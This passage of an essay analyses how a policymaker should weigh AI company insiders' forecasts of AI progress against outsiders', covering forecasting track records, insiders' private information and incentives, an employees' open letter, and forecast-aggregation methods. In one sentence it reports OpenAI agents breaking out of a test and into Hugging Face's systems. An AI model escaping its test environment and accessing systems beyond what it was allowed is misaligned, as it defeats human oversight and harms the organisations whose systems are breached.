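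But this doesn't show that employees of leading AI companies have nothing to add. Nearly three-quarters of the 76 people in the industry group work elsewhere, and unusual views among the other 20 could easily leave the group's median unchanged. Many of the questions were also about 2030 or 2040, and seeing this year's unreleased model may not help much with those.

Inside knowledge should matter more on short-range questions. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, LEAP members forecast the best score on a hard programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five solved.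 Scores on such a small test are noisy, but it is hard to attribute a miss of that size to noise alone.

The same thing happened in spring 2026 with the 80% time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts for the end of the year:

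| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Public | 3 hours |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median was already too low, and more than four-fifths of the increase the experts expected by December had happened in 18 days. An employee who knew of the result in April could have given a much better answer than the median. It is unclear whether anyone did, because the institute's posts on the two surveys give only one median for all experts.

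LEAP also shows that old track records can mislead. In its first three rounds, when superforecasters and experts disagreed, the superforecasters predicted less progress 86% of the time. By spring 2026, they predicted faster progress than the experts on some questions. Their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. An official who gave superforecasters less weight after the 2022 tournament would have been correcting for a caution they no longer showed on that question.

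### What company leaders said in public

The best case for listening to insiders is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of forecasts. Todd, who writes about AI and is a LEAP member, found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

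Outsiders have underestimated both AI companies' revenue and AI's progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences when AI would solve an open problem as difficult as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 put the chance of it happening that year at 5%.

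That survey also shows that expertise differs from inside information, since its respondents were professional AI researchers and their forecasts were about as wrong as anyone else's.

There is much less evidence on company leaders. Outsiders gave numbers in answer to fixed questions, whereas the leaders made remarks in interviews and essays, so somebody has to decide which remarks to count. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger grades the public predictions it considers the loudest. By August it had settled five, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Company leaders made three of the four failed predictions. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI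 agents would join the workforce in 2025. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made the fourth, that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

Leaders can be nearly right in one tally and account for most of the misses in another partly because the tallies draw on different statements. Predictions that attract attention are likely to be extreme, while a writer looking back after a year of fast progress will more readily remember the bold claims that came true. The tallies also treat lateness differently, so a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss in the ledger but only slightly too early by Todd's rule. That rule was fitted after the outcomes were known, when stretching the dates can improve a forecaster's record, so it needs testing on new statements by leaders.

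Some statements are too vague to score by either approach. In January 2025 Amodei predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. A supporter could cite AI's performance in mathematics and programming as evidence that he was right, while a critic could cite its inability to do physical work such as plumbing. Leaders also disagree, so their average accuracy depends a good deal on whom we include. Altman said in January 2025 that human-level AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's current term, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

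Leaders have predicted AI's economic effects less accurately than its capabilities. Altman expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level office jobs by now and is "delighted to be wrong" (The Decoder, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*). He also expected software businesses to be disrupted much faster after GPT-4, and says the economy has a lot of inertia (Asianet Newsable, *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*). Most of the outsiders in Todd's review correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. If E's forecast were about jobs, the record would favour the outsiders.

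Even for capabilities, how forecasters rank depends on the measure used. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks there. On OpenAI's internal work, the 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than projections from METR's chart implied. A forecaster who expected rapid progress could therefore look accurate on the public test but too optimistic about real work. The official's question is about a stated test, so the benchmark record is the relevant one.

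### Private information or a better trend line

If leaders have been more accurate about capabilities, they may have known about unreleased models or just been right to expect the trend in public data to continue. The official needs to know which, because outsiders can copy a better trend line but would need insiders to share private information.

A 2025 survey by the AI Digest suggests that public data could take a forecaster a long way. Epoch AI's analysis covers 421 people, most of whom the AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and social media. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They forecast scores on five tests for the end of 2025:

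| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% around the time of the survey, so some respondents had a better starting point than others. The median forecast was still almost exact. Todd, who answered for LEAP in August 2025 or later, forecast 32% on the same test for the end of *2026* and was more optimistic than most of that panel. AI had passed that level by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. A group of mostly junior enthusiasts thus made a better forecast than a panel of eminent experts,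 and made it months earlier. Access to unreleased models probably doesn't explain the difference.

Todd's account of his own mistakes supports the same conclusion. After progress sped up in 2024, he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. Doubling a score from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as doubling it from 10% to 20%, so scores can stay low for a long time and then rise quickly. Todd says his forecasts improved once he corrected both errors, and neither correction required inside information.

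The distinction changes the official's sums. In the formula from the first example, the aggregate was 0.30 + 0.50*q*, where *q* is the probability that E is fully informed and honest, and the programme became worthwhile once *q* passed 0.40. Suppose the official concludes that A to D have used too slow a trend and that a better reading of the public evidence gives 0.40. The aggregate becomes

0.80*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.40 + 0.40*q*

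and the programme is worthwhile once *q* passes 0.25. The official would be readier to act without having become any more confident in E. There is a risk of correcting twice, though, because A to D may have noticed their past errors and raised their forecasts already.

Skill at extrapolating trends may not carry over to other subjects. The AI Digest respondents forecast test scores accurately, but they expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They gave probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65% to three increases in OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. All three happened, so their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records on AI earned them by taking straight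 lines on logarithmic charts seriously, and that this will help less as politics and economics start to decide what happens. Similarly, in the persuasion tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views about risks by 2100.

### One acceleration, many questions

Another problem is how much evidence these records contain. The tournament's four AI results look like four separate tests of experts against superforecasters. To see how strongly they favour the experts, we can divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiply the ratios:

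(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65

If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But the same improvement in language models drove all four results. If they count as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to the typical one for a single question, about 3 to 1. An official who started with no preference would be 98% confident in the experts' view if the questions were independent, but only about 74% confident if they count as one surprise. The right figure is somewhere between the two, probably closer to 74%.

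The same applies to the tallies of 2025 and 2026. Scores on FrontierMath and programming tests, time horizons and company revenue all rose in the same boom, so a forecaster who habitually expects fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them. We would need a slow period to tell that forecaster apart from a skilled one. The AI Digest survey offers a small check. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected them later, so optimism alone wasn't enough to do well on that set of questions in 2025.

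Outsiders may simply have been unlucky. Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere break down, but also reports that some experts see no problem at all. Their view is defensible. The superforecasters gave the four tournament results an average probability of about one in ten, and if those results were effectively one event, well-calibrated forecasters should be this surprised one time in ten. Todd's forecasts, halfway between the old trend and the new one, may have been sensible too. If both trends seem equally likely to continue, a forecast between them is a fair summary, even though it will be wrong whichever one continues.

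This defence gets weaker each time the error is repeated. Alexander says that leading forecasters have underestimated AI every year. Three independent one-in-ten surprises in a row have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The years are not fully independent, since they are all part of one long acceleration, but forecasters could have learned from each miss before making the next forecast. The repeated misses are good evidence that many outsiders adjusted too slowly, but much weaker evidence that insiders knew something outsiders didn't, since an outsider who adjusted faster would also have beaten the slow ones.

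### What a fair comparison would need

A proper test would ask company employees and outsiders for probabilities on the same questions, each with a resolution date. The organizers would have to choose the questions in advance and include some on which progress might well be slow, such as robots in homes or the effect of AI on wages. That would avoid judging forecasters on statements picked because they were memorable, and make it harder to score well by always predicting rapid change. If a single new model could settle several related questions, the analyst would count them as one piece of evidence. The test would have to run for years to collect enough resolved questions.

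It would also have to separate insiders' private information from their forecasting skill. One way is to ask employees about other companies' models as well as their own. If E beats the outsiders equally on both, E is probably just better at reading trends. An advantage only on models from E's own company would point to private information.

Another way is to ask everyone again after a model's release. Before the release, E says 0.80 and the outsiders average 0.30. If the outsiders move towards 0.80 when they see the model, E's number probably reflected real evidence. If they stay near 0.30 and E stays at 0.80, the two sides disagree about what the evidence means, and E's access did not create the gap. The persuasion tournament suggests such disagreements can last. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion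 barely changed either side's views, even with incentives to share the best arguments.

LEAP could supply some of this, since it already asks everyone the same questions and plans to keep surveying its members through 2028. It would need to report results for employees of leading companies separately and record which of them had seen a relevant model before answering. It would also need to recruit more of these employees, since the original panel had only 20, with perhaps a handful at any one company.

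## What AI company insiders know and what they stand to gain

A researcher who tested the unreleased model, an executive who will decide when to release it and an accountant who only heard about it could all give the official a forecast of 0.80. All three are insiders, but they know different things and may have different reasons for wanting officials to think AI is moving quickly. The official needs to find out what E has seen and what E wants before deciding how far to trust E's forecast.

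### Kinds of private information

The most obvious inside information is how well unreleased models perform. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model.

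Training methods matter because they affect which trends will continue. AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. An insider who knew that could reasonably have given a lower forecast than outsiders did.

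Planned computing power is now partly public. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it disclosed about $895.4 billion of commitments for computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). But outsiders can't tell from those totals how much capacity will go to training new models and how much to serving customers.

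Release dates matter a great deal for the official's question because it is about a public model. Even executives may not know these dates in advance. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out dangerous hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) also reported that export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models unavailable for several weeks, and that US officials' findings forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

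Outsiders probably find it hardest to judge how much AI is speeding up the companies' own research. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. As Anthropic's chief executive, he can compare that impression with internal records. Companies publish some of their internal data, but most readers have to take such statements on trust.

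### Who sees what

Few insiders see all of this. Companies restrict some projects to the people working on them, and employees mostly learn about rivals' models when everyone else does, though they hear some gossip. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee's access closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. Commenters on Shlegeris's post added that trade secrets seem to spread between companies much more than to the public, and that staff who think they know the secret to some capability may ignore outside research on it.

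These gaps can make an honest insider wrong. Suppose E has watched the unreleased model pass the official's test and is sure it would pass again. If the company releases it in time, the answer is yes. If not, some other public model might still pass, and E puts that chance at the outsiders' 0.30. With a probability *r* of release in time, E's forecast should be

*r* + 0.30(1 − *r*) = 0.30 + 0.70*r*

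A forecast of 0.80 therefore implies that *r* is about 0.71. If E tests models but has no part in decisions about releasing them, that value of *r* is a guess. If the executives privately put *r* at 0.20, the right forecast would be 0.44, and the official should not start the programme. The official could guard against this by asking E separately about the model's ability and its release date, then asking someone closer to the release decision about the date.

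### Two and a half months of foresight

Shlegeris estimated the value of inside access with a thought experiment. He imagined choosing between a job at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, with the private information that comes with it, and a crystal ball that shows everything he would otherwise know in *n* months' time, including rumours. The access is worth *n* months if he would be indifferent between the two. His median guess is 2.5 months, and the company staff he asked held similar views.

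Shlegeris's guess is about what he himself would gain. He already talks to company researchers all the time, so someone who reads only published results would presumably gain more. He was also judging information by how much it helps make AI go well. He thinks the most important things to know are how companies train models to behave safely and how they respond when something goes wrong. Knowing these may not help much in predicting a test score. He ranks knowledge of capabilities second and knowledge of algorithms last.

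Some past leads were much longer than 2.5 months. Besides the seven-month wait for GPT-4, Shlegeris cites o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI kept secret for ten months. An early version known as "Q*" existed by November 2023, and o1 came out in September 2024. Shlegeris thinks competition has since made companies release models soon after finishing and testing them. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in spring 2026, but still published test results a month after its staff began using the model.

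Insiders have also been surprised. ChatGPT seems to have been more successful than even the people who worked on it expected, and DeepSeek's V3 model seems to have been much better than most employees of US companies expected. Access to their own company's models would not have helped them much in either case, because ChatGPT's success depended on the public and V3 came from a rival.

We can also use the crystal ball to work out how often an honest insider should have exciting news. Suppose the official's deadline is six months away, and the outsiders' 0.30 comes from a constant chance of a pass each month, about 5.8%. Someone who could see which tests public models will have passed 2.5 months from now would have a 14% chance of seeing a pass and raising the forecast to 1. The other 86% of the time, they would see no pass and should lower it to 0.19, so the average is still 0.30. If every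 insider the official meets has exciting news, then probably those with disappointing news are keeping quiet, some of the others are exaggerating, or the outsiders' forecast was too low.

Shlegeris expects the insiders' advantage to shrink at first as competition speeds up releases, but to grow if AI starts to accelerate AI research. A company that was clearly ahead could then keep its best model for its own researchers without fear of losing customers. Each month of lead would also represent more progress. With a lead of 2.5 months, the tasks AI can complete would be about 28% longer if their length doubles every seven months, and 78% longer if it doubles every three.

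### Models held back from release

By November 2026 something like this seemed to be happening. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report for Axios, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. The sources called the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the public ones and said recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers. Many employees no longer thought the strongest models could be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

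An estimate of 2.5 months now looks too low for capabilities, but the Axios report doesn't give enough information to calculate a better one. Its sources are anonymous and it gives no test scores, so "far more powerful" could describe a lead of a few months or more than a year. Anthropic was more modest in August, when it described the step up to Model 2 as smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Outsiders also know something about unreleased models from their results. Mills notes that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, came from a mathematician at Anthropic working with a Claude model that the company had not released.

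Months may also be the wrong unit for measuring E's lead. If Anthropic never releases Model 2, even someone who could see future public knowledge might never learn how good it was. That makes E more valuable to someone who wants to know what AI can do. But the official asked about public models, and for that question E's evidence is harder to interpret, because the abilities that would let a model pass a difficult test can also make its developer afraid to release it. A more impressive model could therefore have a *lower* value of *r*.

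### Which way motives push

Some insiders have an incentive to exaggerate AI progress because they profit from excitement, but others have reasons to play progress down or say nothing.

| Motive | Who is most likely to have it | Likely effect on stated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Raising money or selling shares | Leaders, and staff who own shares | Faster progress |
| Recruiting | Leaders and managers | Faster progress |
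| Seeking regulation | Some leaders, safety staff | Faster progress |
| Resisting regulation | Other leaders, lobbyists | Slower progress, especially in dangerous abilities |
| Warning the public | Safety staff, some leaders | Faster progress |
| Avoiding alarm | Leaders | Slower progress |
| Keeping secrets | Anyone bound by confidentiality | Slower progress, or no forecast |

The financial motive is large. Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at around $1.5 trillion, including employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares at $83 each, which comes to more than $1.9 billion.

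But a company selling shares also has to look safe. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. The same executive might therefore emphasise different things to a fund manager and to a government official. Alarming reports may not even help the share price. On the morning Axios published its report about unreleased models, Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. This is weak evidence against the theory that frightening stories are good advertising, because it covers only one morning and technology shares had been falling since October.

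Secrecy is easy to overlook because an insider who withholds information may give no sign of it. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. An insider bound by such an agreement might repeat the public consensus. If E had said 0.30, the official could not have told whether the unreleased model was disappointing or E was keeping a secret.

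Leaders and staff can want different things. Several employees told Axios that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit before safety. Staff who own shares have a financial stake too, but a few have acted against it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives two examples. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic in September 2026. Their choices make greed a poor explanation for their warnings but don't show that the warnings are accurate. A former employee's inside knowledge also soon goes out of date.

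Honest insiders may also be biased. 80,000 Hours points out that people who lead AI companies are likely to be unusually optimistic about AI in the first place, which a list of E's shareholdings would not reveal.

### The employees' open letter

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the possible automation of AI research. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day and more than 1,300 by early August. The signatories wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warned that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.

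In *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, Gold (2026) reported that request for CNN as a call for the government to slow AI down. But as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the staff had asked for preparations that would make a slowdown possible later. An official who relied on the headline would have thought the signatories were more certain of imminent danger than their words implied.

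The letter contains no date, probability or test result, so its information lies mostly in who was willing to sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count by Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures with staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who probably know far more about unreleased models than most of their colleagues. But the 1,224 signatories work in the same few companies and read the same internal messages, so their judgments aren't independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 3.3 independent forecasters by the formula used earlier for the outsiders. The low percentages don't imply that everyone else disagreed, since an employee could have many reasons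 not to sign.

Some of the comments beside the signatures are more informative than the letter. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher with a decade in AI, wrote of being surprised "again and again" by the speed of progress, however often she updated her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace "a shock". These remarks suggest that progress inside the companies was fast, and they show that people with inside access had underestimated it.

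The signers' motives are harder to judge. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* was probably not very risky at Anthropic, whose chief executive also signed, or at OpenAI, which endorsed the letter. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that government-backed pacing could make the leading companies indispensable to writing the rules that restrain them. That motive doesn't fit every signer. The chief scientist of Meta's AI division signed, although Meta declined to comment on the letter and was among the first to sign a rival one calling for wider use of downloadable models.

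To weigh the letter, the official should ask how likely it would have been if the signatories had seen nothing unusual. Suppose there was a 60% chance that employees would write it if automated research were close, and a 40% chance if it were not, because many had worried about AI for years and some wanted regulation. The letter then multiplies the odds by 60/40, or 1.5. If the official had put the chance of automation within some period at 20%, it would rise to 27%. If the letter were equally likely in both cases, the estimate would stay at 20%. So a strong enough motive can make a statement worthless as evidence, but the motive alone doesn't make the statement less likely to be true.

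### Is it hype?

David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, replied to Amodei's call for slower progress in September 2026. He told the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI, "I don't see what you see in the lab" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). If their models were frightening enough, he wrote, they should slow down without waiting for permission. He suspected them of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors and lawsuits. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also criticizes Amodei, arguing that his moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned and that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale.

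Alexander replies that the warnings are too widespread and too old to be a sales tactic. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry, which is good evidence that he is sincere. But the official can learn little about Anthropic's latest model from his general worry, since he held it long before that model existed. His statement that progress had sped up since the summer is more useful because it describes a change.

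Outsiders who treat every warning as marketing can make serious mistakes. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how many on the American left suspected that AI was "fake" and distrusted the people warning about it. That changed in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Company leaders' forecasts of capabilities have also recently been more accurate than most outsiders' forecasts, so someone who dismissed them as marketing would have made worse predictions.

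Sacks's challenge does suggest that what companies give up can show whether they mean what they say. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the main stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work, and OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Both steps could cost the companies money, so they are better evidence of real concern than an essay would be. But the official still can't tell from them how a particular model would do on the test.

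## Recovering evidence that only some forecasters hold

Suppose for now that everyone on the panel reports honestly. The official still has to work out how much of E's 0.80 comes from evidence the others lack, and can't do so from the five numbers alone. Asking each person one more question can help, though it works better in a large crowd than on a panel of five.

### The same reports can call for different aggregates

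Suppose an outsider reports 0.30 and E reports 0.80. Suppose also that developers have hit about one in five similar targets on time, so someone who knew nothing about current models would start at 0.20. The right aggregate of the two reports depends on what each forecaster has seen.

| Evidence behind the two reports | Right aggregate |
|---|---|
| Both have the same evidence and are equally skilled | 0.55 |
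| E has everything the outsider has, and more | 0.80 |
| Each has separate evidence | 0.87 |

The first two cases call for averaging and deferring, as before. The last row supposes that E has seen the unreleased model but has not read the public results, and that the two bodies of evidence are independent apart from their link to the outcome. Babichenko and Garber (2018), in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*, give a standard formula for that case. For two forecasters, it multiplies their odds and divides by the starting odds:

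(0.43 × 4) / 0.25 ≈ 6.9

Odds of 6.9 correspond to a probability of 0.87. This is higher than either report because each forecaster's evidence raised the probability from 0.20, and the official should count both increases. If the starting probability had been 0.50, the same two reports would give an aggregate of 0.63, because the outsider's evidence would count against a pass.

E has read the public evidence, so the official's panel is closest to the middle row. But the official knows this only from knowing what E has read, because the numbers 0.30 and 0.80 don't show which forecaster knows more.

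Even someone who knows exactly which evidence each forecaster has seen may not be able to recover it from their forecasts. Babichenko and Garber describe a yes-or-no question with a starting probability of 0.50 and three independent clues, each of which points to the right answer three times out of four. One forecaster sees clues 1 and 2, and the other sees clues 2 and 3. If clue 2 points to yes and the others to no, each forecaster sees one clue on each side and reports 0.50, but someone with all three clues would report 0.25. If every clue is reversed, both forecasters still report 0.50, but someone with all three would report 0.75.

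Letting forecasters see each other's numbers and revise their own doesn't always recover evidence that only some of them hold. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, imagine three equally likely possibilities, only one of which is true. One expert has ruled out one false possibility and a second has ruled out the other, so each gives the true one a probability of 0.50. Together they have enough evidence to be certain. But if each believes the other has ruled out the same possibility, both will stay at 0.50. If they are unsure how far their evidence overlaps, they may settle on about 0.69.

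### Why separate evidence justifies extremising

The partial-information model of Satopää and colleagues turns this problem into a calculation by treating all the evidence that bears on an event as a pool of tiny particles, some counting for the event and some against. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the particles. Forecasters in this model make no errors, so their forecasts differ only because they use different evidence.

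Set the size of the pool to 1, and let δ be the share a forecaster sees and *X* the sum of the particles in it. The unseen particles have a variance of 1 − δ, so the forecaster's probability is

*p* = Φ(*X* / √(1 − δ))

where Φ converts a standard normal score into a probability. A forecaster who sees little stays near 0.50 because the unseen evidence could easily reverse the total.

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both report 0.70. A probability of 0.70 corresponds to a normal score of 0.524, so each has seen a sum of 0.524 × √0.7 = 0.439. If they saw separate particles, their sums add up to 0.878 and only 40% of the pool is still unseen. The right aggregate is

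Φ(0.878 / √0.4) = Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.92

| Share of each forecaster's evidence that the other also has | Right aggregate of 0.70 and 0.70 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92 |
| Half | 0.77 |
| All | 0.70 |

Each forecaster was cautious because they hadn't seen 70% of the evidence. Together they have seen more of it, so the group can be less cautious than either member. Averaging their forecasts keeps all of their individual caution, while extremising the average removes some of it. The benefit of extremising falls quickly as the forecasters' evidence overlaps more, and most of the benefit is gone once they have half the evidence in common. Satopää and colleagues expect extremising to be most useful for large, diverse groups of knowledgeable people, and less useful when people work together, share sources or face a hard problem.

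The model starts at 0.50, so extremising in it means moving the aggregate away from 0.50, towards 0 or 1. For the official's panel, that would be the wrong direction. Doubling the distance between the panel's mean of 0.40 and 0.50 would lower the aggregate to 0.30, as though E had supplied evidence against a pass. E's number is informative because of its distance from 0.30, the probability based on the shared evidence. Doubling the panel mean's distance from 0.30 gives 0.50. To extremise in the right direction, the official therefore needs to know what people would say from shared evidence alone.

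### What pooling rules can guarantee

Other research covers the case where the aggregator doesn't know which forecasters have seen which evidence. *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, by Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, measures a rule by its "regret", the expected squared gap between its aggregate and the forecast of someone with all the evidence. The goal is to find the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

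With two forecasters and no assumptions about how their evidence is related, no way of combining their forecasts has a lower worst-case regret than ignoring both and answering 0.50, which has a worst-case regret of 0.25. This is because two pieces of evidence that are useless separately can settle the question when combined. Suppose each forecaster sees the toss of a different fair coin, and the event happens exactly when the tosses differ. Each forecaster must report 0.50, even though the two tosses together determine the answer.

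The guarantees are much better if one forecaster has everything the other has, even when the aggregator doesn't know which one it is.

| Rule when one unidentified forecaster has all the other's evidence | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| Follow the forecast further from 0.50 | at least 0.0714 |
| Average the two | 0.0625 |
| Best possible rule | 0.0225 |

A regret of 0.0225 corresponds to a typical gap of 0.15, compared with 0.25 for averaging the forecasts. The best rule weights each forecast by its precision, which is higher nearer 0 or 1. But using only the more extreme forecast does worse than averaging, because the better-informed forecaster can be the less extreme one. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster with partial evidence says 0.20, while one who knows more says 0.70, which is closer to 0.5.

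Adding forecasters doesn't necessarily improve the guarantee. If many forecasters have independent evidence of the same kind and the aggregator doesn't know their starting probability, the lowest achievable worst-case regret rises back towards 0.25 as the group grows.

A long record could help more. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, show that an aggregator who knows how each person's forecasts are usually distributed can identify the better-informed of two calibrated forecasters, provided one has all the other's evidence. The aggregator can then follow that person with zero regret. The better-informed forecaster's probabilities spread further towards 0 and 1. If E's past forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 while A's stayed between 0.20 and 0.40, that would be evidence that E usually knows more. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities would also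 spread further, so the official would have to check E's calibration first.

Records can even reveal things that neither forecaster knows. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two calibrated weather forecasters.

| Part of the period | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Actual chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
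| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

When both forecasters give a 1/3 chance of rain, it never rains, and someone who averaged their forecasts would miss this. But learning such patterns takes many similar questions, and few people have long records of forecasting AI. Babichenko and Garber also show that if the kind of evidence changes from one question to the next, an aggregator can't learn the right way to combine forecasts without the starting probability for each question. This probably applies to AI questions, since a forecaster's evidence may be a published score one month and an unreleased model the next.

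In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) ask when averaging is better than trusting an expert picked at random. They assume, roughly, that each additional piece of evidence is worth less than the one before. They then work out how much a rule for combining forecasts guarantees to improve on the starting estimate, as a percentage of the improvement that someone with all the evidence would achieve.

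| Guaranteed share of the possible improvement | 2 experts | 3 experts | 5 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust a random expert | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Average the forecasts | 71% | 52% | 34% |
| Upper limit for any rule that doesn't use the starting estimate | 71% | 56% | 36% |
| Average, then extremise away from the starting estimate | 76% | 60% | 41% |

Averaging is close to the best an aggregator can do with the forecasts alone. Knowing the starting estimate improves the result more than any cleverer formula, which fits what happened when the official tried to extremise without it. In large groups, the recommended extremising factor approaches √3, or about 1.73. Applying that factor to the official's mean, with a starting estimate of 0.30, would give 0.47.

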